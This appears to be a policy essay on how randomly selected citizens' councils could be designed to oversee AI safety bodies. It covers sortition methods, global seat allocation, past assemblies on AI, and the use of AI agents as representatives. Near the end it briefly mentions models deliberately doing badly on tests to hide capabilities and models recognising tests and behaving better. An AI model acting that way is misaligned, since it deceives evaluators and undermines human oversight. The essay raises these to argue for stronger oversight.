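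Volunteers report their own traits, and some lie. Organisers told Baharav and Flanigan that those who lie mostly claim to belong to groups that are short of volunteers, especially when the claim is hard to check. In the two-seat example, a young graduate who passed as an older non-graduate would have a 39 percent chance of selection under LEXIMIN or MAXENTROPY and 29 percent under GOLDILOCKS. When the pool is that small, lying improves a volunteer's chance of selection under every method.

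A larger pool helps protect against lying under two of the methods. Under GOLDILOCKS, the possible gain from a lie shrinks as the pool grows, whereas under LEXIMIN a well-chosen lie can still bring someone's chance of selection close to 100 percent however many people volunteer. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that MAXENTROPY resists lying as well as any method can, though under assumptions that make it hard to compare with GOLDILOCKS. Random invitations also prevent the mass registration that damaged ICANN's election, because a company cannot add uninvited employees to the pool, although it could still coach the few who were invited.

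For a citizens' council, the best choice may be a combination that de Azevedo and Gölz also tested. It takes each volunteer's chance from GOLDILOCKS and then makes the draw as random as those chances allow. This gave panels nearly as diverse as MAXENTROPY's, but the program worked in only 43 of the 86 cases. Where the combination fails, GOLDILOCKS alone seems safer than LEXIMIN, since AI companies and campaigners would both have reasons to try to influence the draw. In seven of the nine cases that Baharav and Flanigan tested, GOLDILOCKS gave the volunteers least likely to be chosen at least 90 percent of the best possible chance, and in the other two it gave them about 70 percent.

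### Replacing people who drop out

Some members drop out before the first meeting. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found higher dropout rates among young people, members of racial minorities, people without permanent housing and those with the least education. Quotas are often meant to bring in these same groups.

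Suppose 20 percent of non-graduates and 8 percent of graduates drop out. A council that starts with 25 of each would end up, on average, with 20 non-graduates and 23 graduates. Drawing 31 non-graduates and 27 graduates would leave an average of about 25 in each group. Some organisers do roughly this, guessing the rates from experience. Others draw a complete second panel and pay its members to attend the first day in case anyone is missing.

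Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulate many possible sets of dropouts and choose the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. On real data, this gave better representation with fewer alternates. But the method does not use a lottery, and Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, found that it often makes particular volunteers certain to be chosen. Their alternative draws a slightly larger panel, designed to stay close to its quotas when members drop out, and keeps each volunteer's chance of being chosen within limits that the organisers set. It also allows for members dropping out together, for example because of bad weather. Narrower limits make the chances more equal but leave the panel further from its quotas after people drop out.

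A standing council would also lose members mid-term. A long-running British panel on energy demand had to replace seven members partway through. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) reports that the organisers used a lottery for the original members but used market research recruitment to find replacements who filled the particular gaps. That was sensible for an energy study, but on a council that oversees a powerful body, it would give whoever runs the recruitment a chance to choose members. It would be better to draw a reserve list on the same day as the council, publish its order in anonymous form, and hold a new draw when the list runs out.

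### A quota on attitudes to AI

The case for such a quota rests partly on how people judge who represents them. Kalayci and colleagues asked people which of two invented assembly members would represent them better. When the descriptions included both party and concern about climate change, party mattered most and climate concern second, ahead of every demographic trait. Respondents were judging individuals, not whole panels, but a sceptic might still distrust a council on AI that was full of worried people, even if it was balanced by age and sex.

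Organisers would first need to know what the public thinks. In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center, at a Swiss technical university, and the University of Geneva held a 40-person assembly on AI. The Center's report, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), also draws on a survey of 734 residents. A random survey of that size has a margin of error of about 3.6 points on an evenly split question, so it could support a quota of 46 to 54 worried members out of 100, but not a narrower one. Organisers should ask the question in a general survey, because people who answer a survey about AI may be unusually interested in it.

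Lying is a bigger danger with this quota than with most, since nobody can check an opinion. In the earlier pool of 200 worried volunteers and 100 others, with 50 seats split evenly, a worried volunteer has a 12.5 percent chance of a seat and anyone else has 25 percent. Pretending not to be worried therefore roughly doubles a worried person's chance. If 30 of the 200 lied, about 31 of the 50 members would really be worried, which is still closer to an even split than the 33 expected without a quota. If more than 50 lied, a quarter of the worried volunteers, the quota would leave the council more lopsided than having no quota.

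People who receive an unexpected letter seem unlikely to lie on that scale, and the organisers can reduce the temptation by asking about AI among several other subjects. They should also include an answer for people who have not thought much about AI. Enthusiasts may volunteer as readily as worriers, and a quota that balanced the two could still miss everyone who has no strong view.

### Checking a draw

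An outsider who wants to know whether a council's draw was fair should ask to see:

- the list the invitations came from, whom it leaves out, and how many letters went to each area
- the wording of the invitation and the pay on offer, since both affect who volunteers
- the number of volunteers in each group, next to that group's share of the population
- the names of any groups of volunteers whom the organisers excluded before the draw, with the reason
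- the quotas, the data behind them, and any that the organisers changed after seeing the pool
- the program, its settings and the source of its random numbers
- the lowest and highest chance that any volunteer had, and how many were certain of a seat
- the council's make-up on traits that had no quota, including attitudes to AI if these were left out
- everyone who dropped out, by group, and how the organisers chose each replacement

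Some records of the draw cannot be fully public. A volunteer's age, job, district and ethnicity may together identify them, and members of a council that judges AI companies might face pressure if their names came out early. The organisers could publish totals and give the complete records to a statistician whom neither they nor the AI safety body had chosen. The statistician could rerun the program to check that it produces the same council.

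## Building a council for the whole world

An engineered pandemic would spread far beyond the country whose AI model helped someone to make it. Yet nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China, which have most of the leading AI laboratories. When the UN opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, it acknowledged that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in the rules (IT-Online, *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*, 2026). A human council would let people from those countries question the bodies that judge AI risk.

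Their governments could ask the questions instead, and the Dialogue already gives every government an equal seat, but governments do not always share other people's priorities. IT-Online reports that, in more than 1,500 written submissions before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Those other groups were mostly organised interests, so the submissions don't show what the wider public would have chosen.

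British taxpayers, who pay for the AI Security Institute, might reasonably object to its being supervised by a global council on which Britain has less than one seat in a hundred. Such a council would have a better claim to supervise a UN agency, or a private evaluator whose reports many governments use.

### Dividing 100 seats

The world has about 8.3 billion people in 2026, according to the UN estimates in INED's *All countries*. If a council divided 100 seats by population, each seat would represent about 83 million people. India would get 17.8 seats, China 17.0 and the United States 4.2, based on the national figures in Worldometer's *most populous countries*. Those three countries, together with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, would hold about half the seats.

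Small countries would almost never have a member. El Salvador and Estonia, whose ambassadors co-chaired the Dialogue, have about 6.4 million and 1.3 million people. In a worldwide lottery, El Salvador would average one member every 13 draws, and Estonia one about every 60. If a new council were drawn every two years, Estonia would wait 120 years on average. Tuvalu, with fewer than 10,000 people, would get a member about once in 9,000 draws.

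Setting a minimum number of seats for each region seems the obvious remedy. The table shows the seats divided by population with no minimum, then with minimums of five and ten seats per region. Northern America here means mainly the United States and Canada.

| Region | People (millions) | No minimum | Minimum of 5 | Minimum of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asia | 4,863 | 59 | 56 | 45 |
| Africa | 1,585 | 19 | 18 | 15 |
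| Europe | 743 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 672 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Northern America | 390 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Oceania | 47 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Even without a minimum, the result depends on how the designers round. Asia's exact share is 58.59 seats and Oceania's is 0.57. In the table, each region gets its whole seats and the leftover seats go to the regions with the largest fractions, so Oceania narrowly misses getting one. The Sainte-Laguë method, which adjusts the number of people per seat until ordinary rounding gives a total of 100, would move one seat from Asia to Oceania.

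A minimum of ten seats per region would take 14 seats from Asia and four from Africa. A person in Oceania would then have 23 times the weight of a person in Asia. India would drop to about 14 seats. Although the minimum is meant to protect the weak, the United States, which has nine-tenths of Northern America's people and the most powerful AI companies, would rise from four seats to about nine.

It would not do much for Tuvalu either, because Australia, Papua New Guinea and New Zealand have more than nine-tenths of Oceania's people. A better design would reserve about five seats for people from countries with fewer than a million inhabitants, in any region, and divide the other 95 by population. India would lose about one seat and the United States about a fifth of a seat.

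The number of seats each country holds also matters less on a council chosen by lottery than among diplomats, because seventeen people drawn at random from India would disagree with one another about most things. Small countries need seats mainly so that somebody notices dangers that people elsewhere would miss.

### The 2021 Global Assembly

The first attempt to draw a citizens' assembly from the whole world was the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, which campaigners and researchers started in 2021 without a mandate from any international institution.

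No list of the world's population exists, so the organisers first picked 100 points on the globe at random, weighted by NASA data on population density, as Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* explains. A place with twice as many people was twice as likely to be picked. If the organisers could then have picked one resident of each place at random, everyone alive would have had about the same chance of being chosen, one in 80 million, because each resident of the larger place would have been half as likely to be picked from it.

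The second step was much less random. Near each point, a local organisation called a community host found four to six candidates, sometimes by approaching people in the street. The organisers then drew one candidate per point, so that the group resembled the world in age, gender, education and attitude to climate change. In their external evaluation, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) ask how random selection can work in a community where everyone knows each other, or how a host can approach strangers where crime is high.

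The points fell in 49 countries. The organisers' report, Global Assembly (2022), says that 98 of the 99 members stayed to the end. They met online for 68 hours over about 12 weeks, mostly in groups of four to six from nearby time zones. Hosts gave them internet access, pay and live translation. The organisers grouped the places partly by language, with clusters for speakers of languages including Arabic, Spanish, French and Portuguese, and used English to exchange ideas between groups.

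The project received $972,535, mostly from charitable foundations, with £100,000 from the Scottish government. That is less than $10,000 per member, and it also paid for local assemblies in which about 1,300 people took part. The low cost depended on meeting online and on a network of more than 120 organisations.

Members wrote a declaration and approved it clause by clause. It called for governments to enforce the Paris climate agreement and for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to include a right to a healthy environment. They presented it on the first day of COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, but did not approve the final version until 18 December, five weeks after the conference ended. Curato and colleagues conclude that the assembly became a potential player in climate governance but struggled to influence negotiations and policy.

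The assembly affected its members more clearly. The share who were very interested in the climate crisis rose from 53 to 69 percent, and 97 percent said the experience had been valuable to them.

The evaluators' most worrying finding for an oversight council is that the assembly often felt like a school. Members treated facilitators as teachers and one another as classmates, and they had few chances to question experts because most testimony was recorded in advance. This may be tolerable when people are learning about climate change, but members of an oversight council need to be able to tell an expert that an answer is not good enough.

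The members' arguments were less diverse than the members themselves. Few questioned whether climate change was real or challenged economic growth under capitalism. The evaluators think the choice of experts may have narrowed the discussion. They also found uneven translation and unclear lines of responsibility among the organisers.

The evaluation was not fully independent. Its lead author chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, and the research centre that led the work was a founding partner. Evaluators sympathetic to the project had little reason to exaggerate its faults, but they interviewed mainly disadvantaged members, so the problems they describe may not be typical.

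### The permanent Global Citizens' Assembly

A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly began in New York in September 2024, with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. Patel and Wilson, who were both involved, wrote in March 2025 that the assembly planned to start deliberating on AI in early 2026. Its subject in early 2026 was food and climate change instead.

The assembly had 105 members from 60 countries and territories, who met online for 42 hours between January and March, according to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*. The organisers again used local hosts, but this time they tilted the draw slightly towards the Global South and places vulnerable to climate change, which reduced the chance of selection for people in richer and safer places.

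Each of the assembly's 22 recommendations won at least 85 percent support, according to *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026) by Rich Wilson, who helps run the foundation that convenes the assembly. Support for one of them, phasing down industrial animal farming, rose by 29 percentage points during the discussions. Wilson takes this to show that people reach such conclusions by themselves when they have time and evidence. He may be right, but the choice of experts could also move opinion this far, as the evaluators of the 2021 assembly suspected. Comparing two groups that heard different experts would help separate these explanations.

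The assembly has better political connections than its predecessor. In November 2025 Brazil, which held the presidency of the COP30 climate conference, launched a "Citizens' Track" linking local assemblies to the global one. PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025) describes this as a direct, formal role for ordinary citizens, but it is a press release. A conference presidency also lasts only about a year. The assembly's website still lists AI governance among its intended subjects.

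### Five designs for global deliberation on AI

The plan for an AI assembly grew out of a 2024 options paper on global citizen deliberation. Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, developed it with the Iswe Foundation and Kiito after a series of meetings with specialists. The paper sets out five designs:

1. Panels of citizens review the results of AI summits and scientific reports.
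2. An independent global assembly on AI deliberates and makes its own recommendations.
3. Organisers hold a series of dialogues in many places around the world.
4. Large numbers of people contribute through a technology-enabled "collective intelligence" process.
5. Funders pay to add AI topics to deliberations that other organisations are already planning.

The independent assembly comes closest to a human council, because the same members can hear an answer and reject it. It would have to become permanent, and it is probably the hardest of the five to organise. A review panel would be cheaper and would have a specific document to examine, but whoever wrote that document would largely set the panel's agenda.

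Local dialogues and online processes reach more people, but they are weaker as oversight because thousands of people in separate meetings cannot easily ask a safety body's director follow-up questions. They could instead tell a council what to ask about. Adding AI as a topic to existing deliberations would suit a first experiment because it needs no new institution, but AI would compete with the original subject for the members' time.

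A sensible design would combine local dialogues with a permanent assembly of about 100 people. The assembly would take questions from the dialogues and review a safety body's main report each year. The options paper also recommended "institutional docking", which means connecting the deliberation to a decision-making institution. Without that connection, even a well-designed assembly could repeat the Glasgow experience.

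### What the Citizens' Track obtained in Geneva

Campaigners have tried to build this connection for AI. Their Citizens' Track on AI Governance, which is separate from the climate initiative of the same name, has about 30 supporting organisations. In its white paper, which Davies summarises in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the campaigners ask the leaders of AI governance to create "docking points" where they would hear and consider evidence from public deliberations around the world. The campaigners also ask funders to pay for local assemblies and cross-border deliberation, and practitioners to produce good evidence and materials for them.

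The campaign also made a written submission to the UN's Global Dialogue. In Geneva it got a workshop at the Palais des Nations, the UN's headquarters there, on 8 July 2026, the day after the Dialogue closed. *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) reports that practitioners, funders and campaigners used the workshop to plan next steps for the Dialogue and for the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the workshop as part of a wider day of events for non-governmental groups.

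This gave the campaign a venue and an audience, but apparently no formal link to the UN process. According to its website, Citizens' Track on AI, the campaign was still publishing recommendations at the end of July for how the next Dialogue could support a citizens' track. By September it was holding workshops in San Francisco, Washington and online to design a toolkit for community assemblies, which could be useful even if the UN never responds.

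The campaign's central request is also quite modest, because a UN official could meet it by hearing evidence from citizens, considering it carefully and then doing nothing. A formal link for a human council would need a deadline for a written reply and a second meeting at which members could question that reply.

### Members who cannot speak freely

Some members would come from countries where criticising the government is dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) counts 91 autocracies and 88 democracies. Excluding people from autocracies would make the discussion freer, but the council could no longer claim to represent the world, since leaving out China alone would remove a sixth of humanity.

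A government could threaten a member's job or family, or offer a reward. The danger would be greater than in a discussion about food, because the council might have to judge whether a national AI project was safe. Democratic governments could interfere too, for instance by refusing members visas to attend meetings.

Suppose China's 17 members all had to vote against censuring a safety body. A simple majority would then require 51 of the other 83 votes, or 61 percent. A two-thirds majority of the whole council would require 67 of the 83, or 81 percent. A high threshold normally protects a safety body from a hasty verdict, but it would also make government pressure more effective.

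Secret ballots would help if the council published only worldwide totals, because results by country would reveal the vote of any member who was the only one from their country. But secret ballots would not protect members when they speak in discussions. The 2021 system of local hosts makes this a particular risk, because hosts were often present during sessions and, in an autocracy, a local organisation may depend on the government's goodwill. A member could not safely disagree with the government through an interpreter who might report the conversation.

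The council could use interpreters based in other countries and keep members' names private during their terms. It could hold sensitive sessions abroad, although members would still have to go home. A few seats for recent emigrants would bring in people who can speak more openly. Emigrants are not a random sample of those who stayed, so they should sit alongside a country's ordinary members rather than replace them.

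### Registers, languages and internet access

Organisers who draw locations from a population map don't need a national register, but they still have to find a person at each one. Survey companies often send an interviewer along a fixed route from a random starting point to call at, say, every tenth house. Hosts could do the same, then choose an adult in the household by lottery and record every refusal. That would cost more than asking around, but an outsider could check it. The organisers of the 2021 assembly also suggest dividing the host's work among more people, which would stop one organisation from controlling recruitment, translation and payment.

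Translation takes time as well as money. When a speaker and an interpreter take turns, a discussion takes roughly twice as long, so 68 hours of meetings might contain only 34 hours of original speech. Relaying everything through English adds another chance of error and favours members who already speak it. Curato and colleagues recommend more languages, common standards for choosing translators and digital tools for live translation. AI should now make translation much cheaper, but the council would need to keep the original recordings so that a member could challenge a translation before a vote.

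Data allowances solved only part of the internet problem in 2021. Some members had power cuts, and others faced danger if they travelled in the evening. The full assembly met on Saturdays at noon UTC, which is 8 p.m. in Beijing and 4 a.m. in California during the northern winter. No single hour suits everyone, so a standing council should rotate its meeting times. It could also pay for members to gather at regional centres with reliable electricity, which would be cheaper than flying them all to Geneva.

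### The lack of a world authority

There is no world parliament to act on a human council's findings, so the council would need to report to some other institution. The UN General Assembly could create the council and invite it to report each year, but governments vote there, and those that disliked the findings could try to cut the council's budget.

Independence from governments has a drawback too. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes the aim of the 2021 assembly as building citizen power independent of institutional power. This left the organisers free to design the assembly as they wished, but nobody in Glasgow had a duty to respond to it.

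One Project, which helped to fund the 2021 assembly, is much more ambitious. Its paper *How to Make AI* proposes a Global AI Assembly as part of a plan to give the public democratic power over AI's rules, goals, profits and ownership. This would require the countries with the leading companies to give up a great deal, which they have shown little interest in doing.

Starting with a single safety body would be more realistic. An international evaluator could write into its own rules that it must answer a human council's questions, and several governments could agree to fund the council for a fixed period. The council could then hold that body to account without waiting for a world government. The council would also need to answer to somebody, since there is no worldwide electorate that could remove its members.

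### AI interviewers and simulated members

AI could make some of this easier, because a chatbot can interview people in their own language, whenever suits them, without a meeting room. AI interviews have also had a far wider reach than any citizens' assembly. Landemore reports that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages in one week.

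But these were one company's users who agreed to an interview, so their answers cannot represent the world's population. People interviewed separately also don't hear one another's arguments, so the interviews work better as a survey than as a council.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that each interview a person and then argue on that person's behalf. The 746 participants helped divide an AI safety budget among competing priorities by joining a discussion themselves, having an agent represent them, or giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone.

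Most participants preferred to take part themselves, but they liked having an agent better than relying on the single model. The agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. The comparison probably understates the value of real deliberation, because each participant in the direct discussion talked only to AI agents and so never had the experience of changing another person's mind.

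A separate experiment with simulated people suggests how unequal this kind of representation could be. In 5,947 deliberations, Anthis and colleagues compared each person's preferred budget with the group's final one. To score how closely the two matched, they added up the differences and subtracted half the total from 100. If someone wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent among four priorities and the group chose 25 percent for each, the differences would add up to 40 and the score would be 80.

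People got closer to what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. If members of a human council used such agents, those with better instructions or a better model could therefore gain power beyond what their seats gave them. The organisers could require everyone to use the same model and message length, but any bias in that model would then affect every member.

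That bias could be large. Landemore describes an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society in the survey. The answers also tended to show a narrower range of moral views than exists across the world. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents with different political positions shifted towards their model's default views during a debate.

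This would be especially harmful when a council decides how much risk is acceptable. Suppose half the world would accept a small chance of catastrophe for better medicine and the other half would accept none. If the agents all drifted towards a cautious compromise, they would report a consensus that hardly any of the people they represented shared. In the first, open-ended experiment by Anthis and colleagues, which also used simulated people, every deliberation ended in the earliest round allowed because the agents already agreed.

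There is also a conflict of interest, because many AI safety bodies test models from the same few companies that would supply the agents. If those agents voted on whether a safety body had been too lenient, a company's product would help judge the body that examines that company. Using several companies' models would reduce any one company's influence, but the models might share blind spots.

AI interviews would be more useful before the members meet. Thousands of interviews could show a human council worries that its 100 members might otherwise miss, and people in small countries could contribute without waiting decades for a seat. The members should be able to read anonymised transcripts as well as the AI's summary, because the summary could easily leave out a minority view.

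## Informing members about technical and secret matters

Most members of an oversight council would know little about AI testing when they joined, but would have to judge work that is highly technical and sometimes secret. Since 2023, organisers in several countries have brought ordinary people together to discuss AI, and the results give some idea of what council members could do with good information.

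### Recent assemblies and forums

The organisers of the Swiss assembly of November 2025 sent letters to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 offered to attend, and the EPFL AI Center drew 40 of them. They met for two full weekends to discuss what role AI should play in society. The members chose five issues themselves and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI and an independent body to audit good practice.

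In an exit survey of 39 members, the average member had a more favourable view of AI than at the start. The final report includes no test of members' knowledge, so it is unclear how much they learned. The organisers' web page, EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, offers the report to policymakers as a "compass" and mentions no duty for them to reply to it.

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, asked the narrower question of how the county government should use AI. Its council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold an assembly, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). Thousands of residents received invitations, and the organisers picked a demographically representative group from those who replied. Members met for three weekends in spring 2026 and received $500 each.

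KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) says the assembly had 29 members, while the organisers' page, National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, gives 40, roughly the number originally planned. The voting supports the lower figure. A recommendation needed 80 percent support, and one failed with 79 percent, which matches 23 votes out of 29 but no whole number of votes out of 40. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* puts the assembly's work at more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 34 hours each for 29 people.

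The assembly passed 35 recommendations, including that county staff disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails and that humans make all final decisions. Some members told KNKX that their views had changed. A software engineer who had come to promote efficiency now gave more weight to social effects, and a woman who had hoped to stop the county from using AI now saw its value for translation.

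These are only anecdotes, and a formal evaluation may not be fully independent. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* lists FIDE North America as both design adviser and evaluator. The county council recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*) but does not appear to have turned any of the recommendations into law.

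Rose mentions "Utah Common Ground Panels on AI" alongside the Snohomish assembly, but the meetings described in The Daily Universe's *Utah Common Ground leads public forums on AI policy making* were open to anyone. People gathered online or in a public library and listed AI's benefits and dangers, and the facilitator told them that they were not deciding policy. An online poll found 93 percent support for stronger precautions when young people use AI. One organiser said citizens' assemblies can be too expensive for small towns. The cheaper format is a reasonable way to start a conversation, but the participants selected themselves, and nobody seems to have measured what they learned.

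Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has worked on a larger scale. It uses Deliberative Polling, which surveys a sample of the public before and after they read balanced briefing materials, discuss the subject in small groups and question experts. In November 2025 the lab worked with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft to hold a forum on AI agents for 503 people from the United States and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but were more open to the riskier uses if, for example, the user had to approve the final action.

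A company designing an agent could use that answer, though no company had promised to follow it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarises the findings and expresses hope that the forum will be a "blueprint" for further discussion, but does not commit Meta to changing any product.

A month earlier the lab had asked 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado about Colorado's AI law, which covered automated decisions about things like jobs, healthcare and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* also describes control groups totalling 340 people. Rose notes that Colorado had repealed and replaced the law by the following June. A council could likewise spend months learning the details of a rule that is then replaced.

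### Earlier panels and what followed

The UK People's Panel on AI met in the week of the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023. Connected by Data recruited 11 people by lottery to attend public events around the summit and give their verdict. They asked for a global AI governing body that included citizens and a central role for citizens in British AI governance, but got neither. At a one-day meeting in 2026, 99 people, mostly from organisations with a stake in AI, were still calling for a permanent UK citizens' assembly on the subject, according to Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

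Another experiment from 2023 did influence a product. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, according to *Let the Public Govern AI* in Tech Policy Press. The participants proposed principles online and voted on one another's. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result and later added one of the project's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The experiment shows that companies can use the public's values. But the participants heard no experts and held no discussions, so it provides little evidence about whether people can learn technical material.

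Meta's Community Forums used Stanford's method. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekend in October 2023 when 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave. A year later, about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents. The industry-wide forum has since adopted the format. Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, says that many early experiments in public input were treated as "nice to have" and kept apart from core governance.

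Governments have held panels too. From February to April 2024, the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union brought together 60 Belgians drawn by lot. Their nine main messages, in *Une vision citoyenne sur l'intelligence artificielle au sein de l'Union européenne* (2024), cover subjects such as work, education and the environment. But the European Parliament passed the AI Act in March, while the panel was still meeting. A later panel of about 150 randomly selected EU citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democratic resilience, with AI as one topic among many. The Commission says the recommendations will inform its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

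### What lay members can judge

People learn at these events, although few organisers have measured it well. In Meta's 2023 forum, more participants came to agree that chatbots replicate biases in their training data, which is true and unflattering to Meta. The share who agreed rose by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States, and by 3 to 4 points in Brazil and Germany.

According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants in the 2024 forum understood some facts better afterwards but still had difficulty with more technical points. One was hallucination, when a model produces false or nonsensical statements. Members of an oversight council would face harder ideas, such as a model deliberately doing badly on a test to hide what it can do.

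The assemblies were better at judging values. One group in Snohomish proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15 percent, while others preferred 5 percent. Lay people are entitled to settle this disagreement because it is about how much error they are willing to live with. They can also say which errors matter most, since missing a heart attack is worse than misspelling a caller's name. They are less suited to checking whether an auditor has measured the error rate properly.

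Suppose a safety body reports that it asked a model 300 dangerous questions and got no dangerous answers. If the model gave dangerous answers 1 percent of the time, it would still pass this test about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300). The result is good evidence that the rate is below about 1 percent, but not that it is zero. At a rate of 1 percent, a million such questions would produce about 10,000 dangerous answers.

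Once someone has explained this, lay members can decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They are much less likely to notice for themselves that the 300 questions were too easy, or that the model may have recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

None of these assemblies tried to audit a technical evaluation or had to get answers from an unwilling agency. The Snohomish members could not question the officials whose work they were discussing, because the county executive did not let its staff attend. Several members and a county councillor wanted them there, but the executive said that keeping staff away would protect the independence of the process. The assembly proposed an oversight board that would include independent technical experts, which suggests that members saw the limits of what they could check themselves.

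Jurors decide fraud and medical negligence cases with help from trained lawyers on both sides, who ask most of the questions, and a judge, who can order a witness to answer. Juries are sometimes cited as proof that lay people can handle complicated evidence, but a council would need similar help.

### How a briefing can steer the result

Participants often become more favourable to AI during these events. In Meta's 2023 forum, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, from 50 to 54 percent in the United States and from 66 to 75 percent in Spain. The Swiss members also came to view AI more favourably. In a controlled Deliberative Poll by Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, listed on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, support for AI in public services grew as people learned about particular uses.

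Familiarity may make AI less frightening, or the briefings may have presented the case for AI more persuasively than the case against it. The available comparisons cannot separate these explanations. Meta's control group answered both surveys but received no briefing and took part in no discussion, so comparing it with the forum group can show only the effect of the whole event. Even that comparison is imperfect, because 74 percent of the control group finished, compared with 39 percent of those invited to the forum, and people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may respond differently from people who only fill in a form. A council's organisers could learn more by surveying members before the briefing, after it, and again after the discussion.

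The Swiss assembly shows how much one institution can control. The EPFL AI Center organised, hosted and partly funded it, and one of the centre's professors gave the main introduction to AI. The members later proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. They may well have reached this view on their own, since 57 percent of people in the earlier survey already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. They also rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but this is weak evidence because people cannot easily detect bias in a briefing on a subject they are just starting to learn. Frazier's plan to have government and industry experts compile three months of training material carries a similar risk.

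Choosing the questions gives organisers even more influence. The industry-wide forum asked about issues companies were already considering as they developed agents, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. Participants could say when an agent should ask for permission, but had less chance to say that companies should slow down or stop.

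In Snohomish, one member complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental harm done by data centres. The head of the organising group replied that they had to concentrate on what the county controls. Several members wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to put them in an appendix. The staff of an oversight council should have to add a subject to the agenda if, say, a fifth of its members want it, so that members do not have to negotiate.

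A briefing can also mislead without containing a false statement. In the earlier example, the safety body could tell members that the model passed all 300 tests, or that it might still fail once in every 100 attempts. Both are accurate, but members who hear only the first will probably be less worried.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of how opinions shift in deliberation, suggests why such choices matter. When participants voiced support for a position, the group tended to move towards it, especially if they gave good reasons. The novelty of an argument made no such difference. It is encouraging that people respond to reasons, but this also gives an advantage to whoever supplies the best-prepared arguments.

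### Opposing experts, chosen witnesses and the council's own staff

The usual remedy is to have members hear from experts who disagree. At Meta's forums, small groups agreed on questions and then put them to panels of experts with competing views. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts. For the industry-wide forum, academics and nonprofits checked the materials.

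Hearing two experts disagree helps members see which claims are in dispute, but whoever picks the experts decides which disagreement members hear. For example, a debate between two evaluators over whether a test was good or excellent would leave out a critic who thinks the safety body tested for the wrong danger. Hearing opposing experts can also make a weak position look as strong as a well-supported one, so members should hear how many specialists hold each view, if that is known.

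Members could instead choose some witnesses themselves. In Snohomish they would probably have called county staff. But newcomers don't know whom to ask, and may choose people they have seen on television. A council could invite the safety body, AI companies and their critics to nominate witnesses, publish a short statement from each, and let members choose after their first few meetings. Members should also be able to call the people who ran a test, because a director may not know about a problem that a junior researcher noticed.

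The third option, for the council to hire its own technical staff, comes closest to filling the gap that the assemblies have left. Opposing experts can explain a published result, but staff with access to the records can also rerun part of a test, check what the safety body left out, and help members write questions that are hard to evade. If the director answers a different question, the staff can point this out before the meeting moves on.

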